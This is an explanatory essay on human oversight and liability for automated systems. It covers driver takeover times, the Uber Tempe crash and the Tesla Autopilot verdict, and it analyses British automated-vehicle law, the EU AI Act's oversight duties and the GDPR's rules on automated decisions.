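SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. At Level 3, the driver may do something else while the car drives, but must take over when the system signals. A Level 2 driver may get no warning, because the system may not detect its own mistake.

At 110 km/h a car travels about 153 metres in five seconds. Whether five seconds is enough depends on takeover time, which runs from the warning or hazard that requires a driver to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, although the slowest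 group had a 60-second countdown and so had little reason to hurry.

| Condition | Average takeover time | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 2.72 s | 83 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 69 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 121 m |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s | 78 m |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s | 110 m |

Suppose a lorry is standing 153 metres ahead. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to start braking, then brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 150 metres, just avoiding it. A driver holding a phone who takes 3.61 seconds to start braking just as hard hits the lorry at about 66 km/h.

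Drivers on real roads may well be slower than these averages. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and the car gave a warning in 486 of the 520 measurements. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, whereas someone on a real motorway might go months between emergencies. The standard deviation is calculated from group averages, so it understates how much individuals vary. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some participants could have been much slower than their group's average, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The analysis measured how soon drivers acted but did not assess how well they did so.

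### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had modified the car, a Volvo, to drive a mapped route by itself. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The car performed the whole driving task, but it needed as much supervision as a driver-assistance system does.

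The car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from Uber's data and from a camera that faced the driver:

| Seconds before impact | The system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Is looking down |
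| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software discarded the record of where she had been whenever it changed her classification, so it could not recognize that she was walking steadily across the road. It also did not allow for pedestrians intending to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect this.

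Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Vasquez got no alert during that second. When it ended, the car still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. Even an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late, since drivers in the urgent experiments took 2.25 seconds on average. The arrangement could therefore work only if the safety driver noticed the danger before the system detected it.

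The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. But Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it.

### What Uber had decided beforehand

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

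About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The second person's main job had been to record unusual events, but they could also have spotted a hazard. If two people each look away 34 per cent of the time, independently, both are looking away at once only about 12 per cent of the time. A colleague in the next seat might also have discouraged Vasquez from streaming a show.

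Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the driver-facing camera. They still caught 18 safety drivers breaking the company's phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, which should have made them suspect that others were breaking it too. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 versions and slowed to less than 16 km/h before hitting her in the other three.

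After the crash, Uber restored the second crew member, whom it could have kept all along. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

### Who faced prosecution

In March 2019, county attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

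Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while the show played, according to Fox News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

Critics see this outcome as a moral crumple zone, in which a person with limited control takes the blame for an automated system. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that, while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The blog post *This morning’s Observer column* gives Vasquez as an example, along with the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France plane.

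One could reply that Vasquez neglected a real duty. Uber had trained her and banned phones, the brakes and steering worked, and Herzberg was in clear view for more than five seconds. Vasquez's control over the car was limited only because she wasn't looking. If nobody could blame a supervisor in her position, supervisors would have less reason to pay attention.

This is a good reason to hold Vasquez responsible, but it does not excuse Uber. She had the power to stop the car, but effective oversight also requires sustained attention, and the NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber knew that its safety drivers used their phones, and it left one person alone in a monotonous job. Elish's idea fits how blame was distributed better than it fits Vasquez's conduct, because the criminal courts punished her for failing in the last six seconds but punished nobody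 for the decisions made in the previous months.

However, the threshold for criminal liability is high, and the prosecutor may have been right that Uber's failings did not meet it. A financial regulator can act against a manager for failing to take reasonable steps, even if no crime has occurred.

### The verdict against Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

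In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver, McGee, 67 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee's neglect was therefore not a complete defence for Tesla. The punitive damages also give Tesla a much stronger reason to change its design than one might expect from its share of the blame.

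Tesla argues that McGee's negligence, not any defect in the car's design, caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

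In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, and its allies urged the court to vacate the verdict. They argue that it would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the jury's figures, that limit would be about $128 million.

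The Chamber's objection is unpersuasive because the danger was foreseeable. The NTSB had already investigated a 2016 crash in Florida in which a driver relied too much on Level 2 automation. It then recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention and to alert them.

### Britain's opposite design

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes responsibility away from the person in the driving seat only if the car passes a self-driving test. As JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains, the car must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Uber's test car and a driver-assistance system like the one McGee was using would both have failed, so the person in the driving seat would have remained the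 driver, with all of a driver's duties.

When an authorised car's self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". The law firm SHMA quotes the Act's definition: the user is in a position to control the vehicle "but is not controlling it". During this time, the Act shields the user from liability for most offences arising from how the car drives. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for the driving. Other cars will be able to complete whole journeys without a user-in-charge, under a licensed operator.

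The user-in-charge still has to take over when the car issues a transition demand, a warning that it needs a driver. Suppose the rules allow ten seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h covers about 306 metres. If one user in 1,000 needs longer and a fleet issues 500,000 demands a year, users will miss the deadline about 500 times. The car must therefore be able to stop safely without help. If a user who missed a demand automatically took the blame for a crash that followed, the Act would recreate the moral crumple zone at handover.

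The UK government asked about transition demands and sanctions in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence it opened in December 2025. The law firm Shoosmiths notes that the government also sought views on the company's continuing duties and the user's legal responsibilities, so important details of the new division of blame are unsettled.

Parts of the Act already apply. The rules on permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving will follow on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The government also consulted until September 2026 on ten draft safety principles, which aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The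 law firm CMS expects full implementation, including the authorisation scheme, in the second half of 2027. Until that scheme starts, nobody can become a user-in-charge and receive the Act's protection.

### Responsibility above the moment of decision

The British Act and named-manager accountability in banks both place responsibility with someone who has time to act. A bank manager who does not review each loan, and an authorised company that will not steer each car, can still test a system for months, restrict its use or withdraw it. The decisions that left Herzberg's safety dependent on Vasquez's attention were of this kind, and whoever made them had more than two seconds to do so.

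The Act holds a company responsible for how the car drives, whereas a bank manager is personally responsible for taking reasonable steps. If a thoroughly tested car runs a red light, the company cannot pass the blame to the person in the driving seat. Under the banking approach, a manager who had overseen the same tests might face no sanction. But a large company may treat a fine as a business expense, while a manager who could lose their career has a more personal reason to object to a proposal to halve the crew.

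Naming a manager would have achieved little at Uber unless that person also had the expertise and authority to refuse unsafe tests. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations filled the role without experience in safety management. A regulator that punished him after the crash might only have shifted the blame to someone more senior who also had little control over what went wrong.

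As in the TSB case, investigators could establish what the company had done without explaining why its software went wrong. Logs recorded each classification the software made, and company records showed who was in the car and how rarely anyone checked the cameras.

Arizona could have asked Uber about these risks before the crash, but it had no process for approving tests on safety grounds. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that experts evaluate it before the state grants a permit.

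## European law on human oversight

The European Union wants companies in every industry to settle how people will oversee a risky AI system before they sell or use it. Arizona, by contrast, let Uber test its cars without first asking how the company would keep its safety drivers attentive. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and the GDPR, its data protection law, restricts important decisions made without human involvement. Neither law depends on a licence, so together they are the main alternative to extending named-manager accountability beyond finance.

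An AI system can count as high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its intended use is on a list in the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control, the courts, and the pricing of life and health insurance among the listed areas.

### What the overseer must be able to do

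The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's main rule on oversight. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things. Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores 300 job applicants, and a recruiter oversees it:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults. The recruiter might need to know that the provider tested the tool on very few people with career breaks.
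- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 70 might mean a 70 per cent chance of doing well in the job, or only a better result than 70 per cent of applicants.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output. The recruiter must be able to interview the applicant in 250th place.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely.

Article 14 does not require anyone to trace how the tool reached a score. A provider can therefore sell an opaque system if the provider documents the system's limits well and lets the overseer reject the output. This approach is closer to validation than to the strict explainability standard in the first version of the finance proposal.

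The rule on automation bias is the weakest of the five because people can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Article 14 also does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It covers a reviewer's need for power and knowledge much better than the need for attention and motivation.

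The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly accepted 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 4 per cent would get past both. In practice the figure would probably be higher, because a close lookalike may fool both people. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

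### Who carries the duty

Providers have to make oversight possible, and under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

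"Support" could become the most useful item in that list, because a regulator could argue that a reviewer with 72 seconds for each file lacks it. But Article 26 sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The division of duties may also make it hard to say who failed. Suppose the recruiter approves a bad ranking after checking 200 applicants in an hour, on a screen where the score is in large type and the CV is two clicks away. The provider, which designed the screen, and the employer, which set the workload, can each blame the other for the recruiter's automation bias.

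These duties normally fall on organisations. A doctor in sole practice could be a deployer and bear them personally, but a hospital's chief executive does not become personally liable under Article 26 when the hospital breaks it. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not require a statement showing which executive approved the system, set the caseload or refused to pay for testing. The people a deployer must identify are the overseers, who may be junior staff, whereas a British bank must identify someone much more senior.

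The Act defers to existing financial regulation in one respect. A financial firm that follows the governance rules in EU financial services law automatically satisfies the duty to monitor its high-risk systems. The Act gives other industries no equivalent. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin will supervise AI in regulated financial services, while the Federal Network Agency has the central role for other sectors, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

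Investigators may also lack evidence. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, although other laws may require longer. A hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them long before a case as slow as TSB's reached a decision.

The AI Act does not itself provide compensation for harm. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove their cases, but withdrew it in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, allows courts to presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could help a patient injured by a faulty device. It would do little for someone who lost only a job or a loan, because the directive covers injury, damaged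 property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone.

### The postponed start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses, but the EU amended the AI Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

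The main reason was a shortage of technical standards. A provider that follows an officially published European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

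The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. But Legal 500 explains that a system already in use on the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could install a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years outside the rules, as long as its design did not change significantly. This also gives providers a reason to delay improvements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, set a final date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

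### Why adding a reviewer does not lower the risk class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. A provider cannot exempt a system from the high-risk duties "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", even if a person makes the final decision.

Systems with a minor role can be exempt, such as those that carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions could qualify. A tool that recommends refusing a particular claim would not count as preparatory, even if the officer is free to disagree, because the Commission regards a specific recommendation as decisive. A listed system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their performance at work, is always high-risk. A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting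 one system into several harmless-looking modules.

Bauer reads the draft as keeping a system in the high-risk class if the added reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output. The Commission's general rule is broader and keeps the system in that class even if the reviewer has full power to overturn the output. If the reviewer lacks that power, the system also fails Article 14's requirement that someone be able to override it.

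The quality of human review affects classification in one narrow case. A system that compares finished human decisions with past ones, such as a check for inconsistent exam marking, can be exempt if its findings change a decision only after "proper" human review. The Commission says the reviewer must consider both the evidence behind the original decision and the discrepancy the system found.

The guidelines were still a draft in November 2026, according to Legal 500. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers also assess for themselves whether an exemption applies, so a generous self-assessment may go unnoticed until a regulator investigates.

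### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Organisations may still automate such decisions when a contract makes this necessary, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

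Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If having a clerk click "confirm" counted as human involvement, any firm could easily avoid the article. European data protection authorities therefore advise that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no useful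 remedy, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

The ruling does not specify how strongly a decision may rely on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may have found other good reasons for most of the refusals. The bank could test this by giving some of the same files, without scores, to other staff. If they refused only 60% of those applicants, the score would clearly be shaping the decisions.

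The SCHUFA ruling also affects who must explain a decision. Under Article 15, people subject to these automated decisions are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Without the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that only the mobile operator had made a decision about the Austrian customer, and that it therefore owed her no such explanation. Dun & Bradstreet also claimed trade secrecy. In its 2025 ruling on her case, the Court of Justice held that a firm making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law cannot contain a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

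Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also lets organisations automate significant decisions on wider grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

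Human involvement is therefore a duty under the AI Act, but under data protection law it takes the decision outside the special safeguards of Article 22. A bank that appoints a competent loan officer with real authority owes the applicant less under that article, even if the officer rarely recognises the system's mistakes. The AI Act partly fills this gap. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not a human took part.

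| | AI Act | Data protection law (EU and UK) | British banks (SM&CR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duty | Provider and deployer | The organisation that makes the decision, which in the EU can be a scoring agency | A named senior manager, alongside the firm |
| Effect of a reviewer with real authority | Helps to meet the duty but does not lower the risk class | Takes the decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions | May help to show reasonable steps |
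| What the affected person can demand | Notice and an explanation | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision | Nothing under the regime itself |

### A test in hiring and lending

A reviewer can have every power the law requires and still make no difference. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this in an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated by gender or was designed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants, as well as with policymakers and specialists in fair AI.

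The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when the fair system made the recommendations, although their own biases still affected the results. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

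The experiment compared whole systems, not individual recommendations. If reviewers also followed right and wrong recommendations equally often, *d* would equal *f* in the earlier formula, and review would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than half the time.

The participants made their choices in a study, and real recruiters might take more or less care. But the result fits the insurance example, in which reading single files seldom revealed an unfair pattern. It also suggests that an employer should spend its money first on a fair system, because replacing the discriminatory system with a fair one reduced bias, while putting professionals in charge of the discriminatory one did not.

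### Whether anyone can meet the demand

Scholars disagree about whether a law like Article 14 can work. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a practical safeguard against risks that technical measures don't remove, provided that organisations divide the work among several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-drafted report for one patient while a developer monitors accuracy across many patients for signs of decline. A compliance officer might order retraining if patient reports revealed a problem. On this view, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment failed at a task that should have gone to someone with data on the whole system. Article 26 allows such layers, but a deployer can also try to comply by assigning all oversight to the person using the system.

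Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, doubt that people can do what the Act expects of them, much the same objection that Ben Green makes to government policies on algorithms. They also criticise the Act for requiring fairness without saying how to measure it. An overseer who must prevent discrimination therefore has to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, as the insurer does.

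Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires only measures that are "appropriate and proportionate". This makes compliance possible but also makes the duty easier to satisfy without effective oversight. The duty is harder to apply to a system that nobody can oversee effectively, perhaps because it acts too fast or its errors look exactly like its correct outputs. A literal reading of Article 14 should keep such a high-risk system off the market, since providers must design for effective oversight. If regulators instead accept a trained employee and a stop button, the critics will have been right about the law's effect.

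The third view is that oversight duties mainly shift blame. Gaube and colleagues partly share this concern, warning that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. The AI Act does not fine the recruiter who approves a discriminatory ranking, but her employer can discipline her and tell the regulator that it had assigned a trained person with full authority, as Article 26 requires. The rule on support gives her some protection, because she can question whether she had enough time and information. She would be better protected if the law also identified the executive who decided how much of each she got.

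### Proof before deployment

These disputes would be easier to settle if companies had to show that their oversight worked. Bauer observes that a regulator can check whether a firm assigned and trained an overseer, but cannot tell from the output whether that person could have caught an error.

His solution is a financial pledge. Suppose a firm sells AI-drafted tax reports that accountants check, each worth €10,000 to the client, and promises to pay if a report fails. If clients can prove only half of all failures, the pledge has to be at least €20,000 to make up for the failures they cannot prove:

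minimum pledge = value of the work ÷ probability of proving a failure

If 5 per cent of drafts are faulty and skilled accountants correct four out of five, the firm pays for 0.5 per cent of its reports, at an average cost of €100 per report. A rival whose accountants only sign pays for 2.5 per cent, or €500 per report. The pledge is cheaper for the firm with real oversight, so clients can treat it as evidence of that oversight.

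Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, acknowledges that courts in some countries would reduce the pledge to the client's actual loss, and he knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skills as a reason to enforce a larger amount. Insurers have also begun to exclude generative AI from their cover, which leaves less money to back such promises. Even an enforceable pledge would protect only the client who bought the service, so a rejected job applicant, who has no contract with the provider, would receive nothing.

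Green's proposal would reach more of the people affected. He would require an agency to justify a system and test the proposed oversight in advance, then submit that evidence for democratic review and approval. This suits public bodies better than private employers, which would not want to publish their recruitment methods.

The European standards are still unfinished, so a standard on oversight could also specify that providers test their systems with the kind of people who will use them, plant known errors among correct outputs, and report *d*, *f* and the remaining error rate for each group. The draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing already suggest a similar approach. For most listed uses, however, the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance, so a regulator would need access to the test data to detect a misleadingly favourable result.

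The deployer would have to repeat the test with its own staff and caseload, because recruiters who catch 60 per cent of planted errors when they have ten minutes per applicant may catch far fewer when they have one minute.
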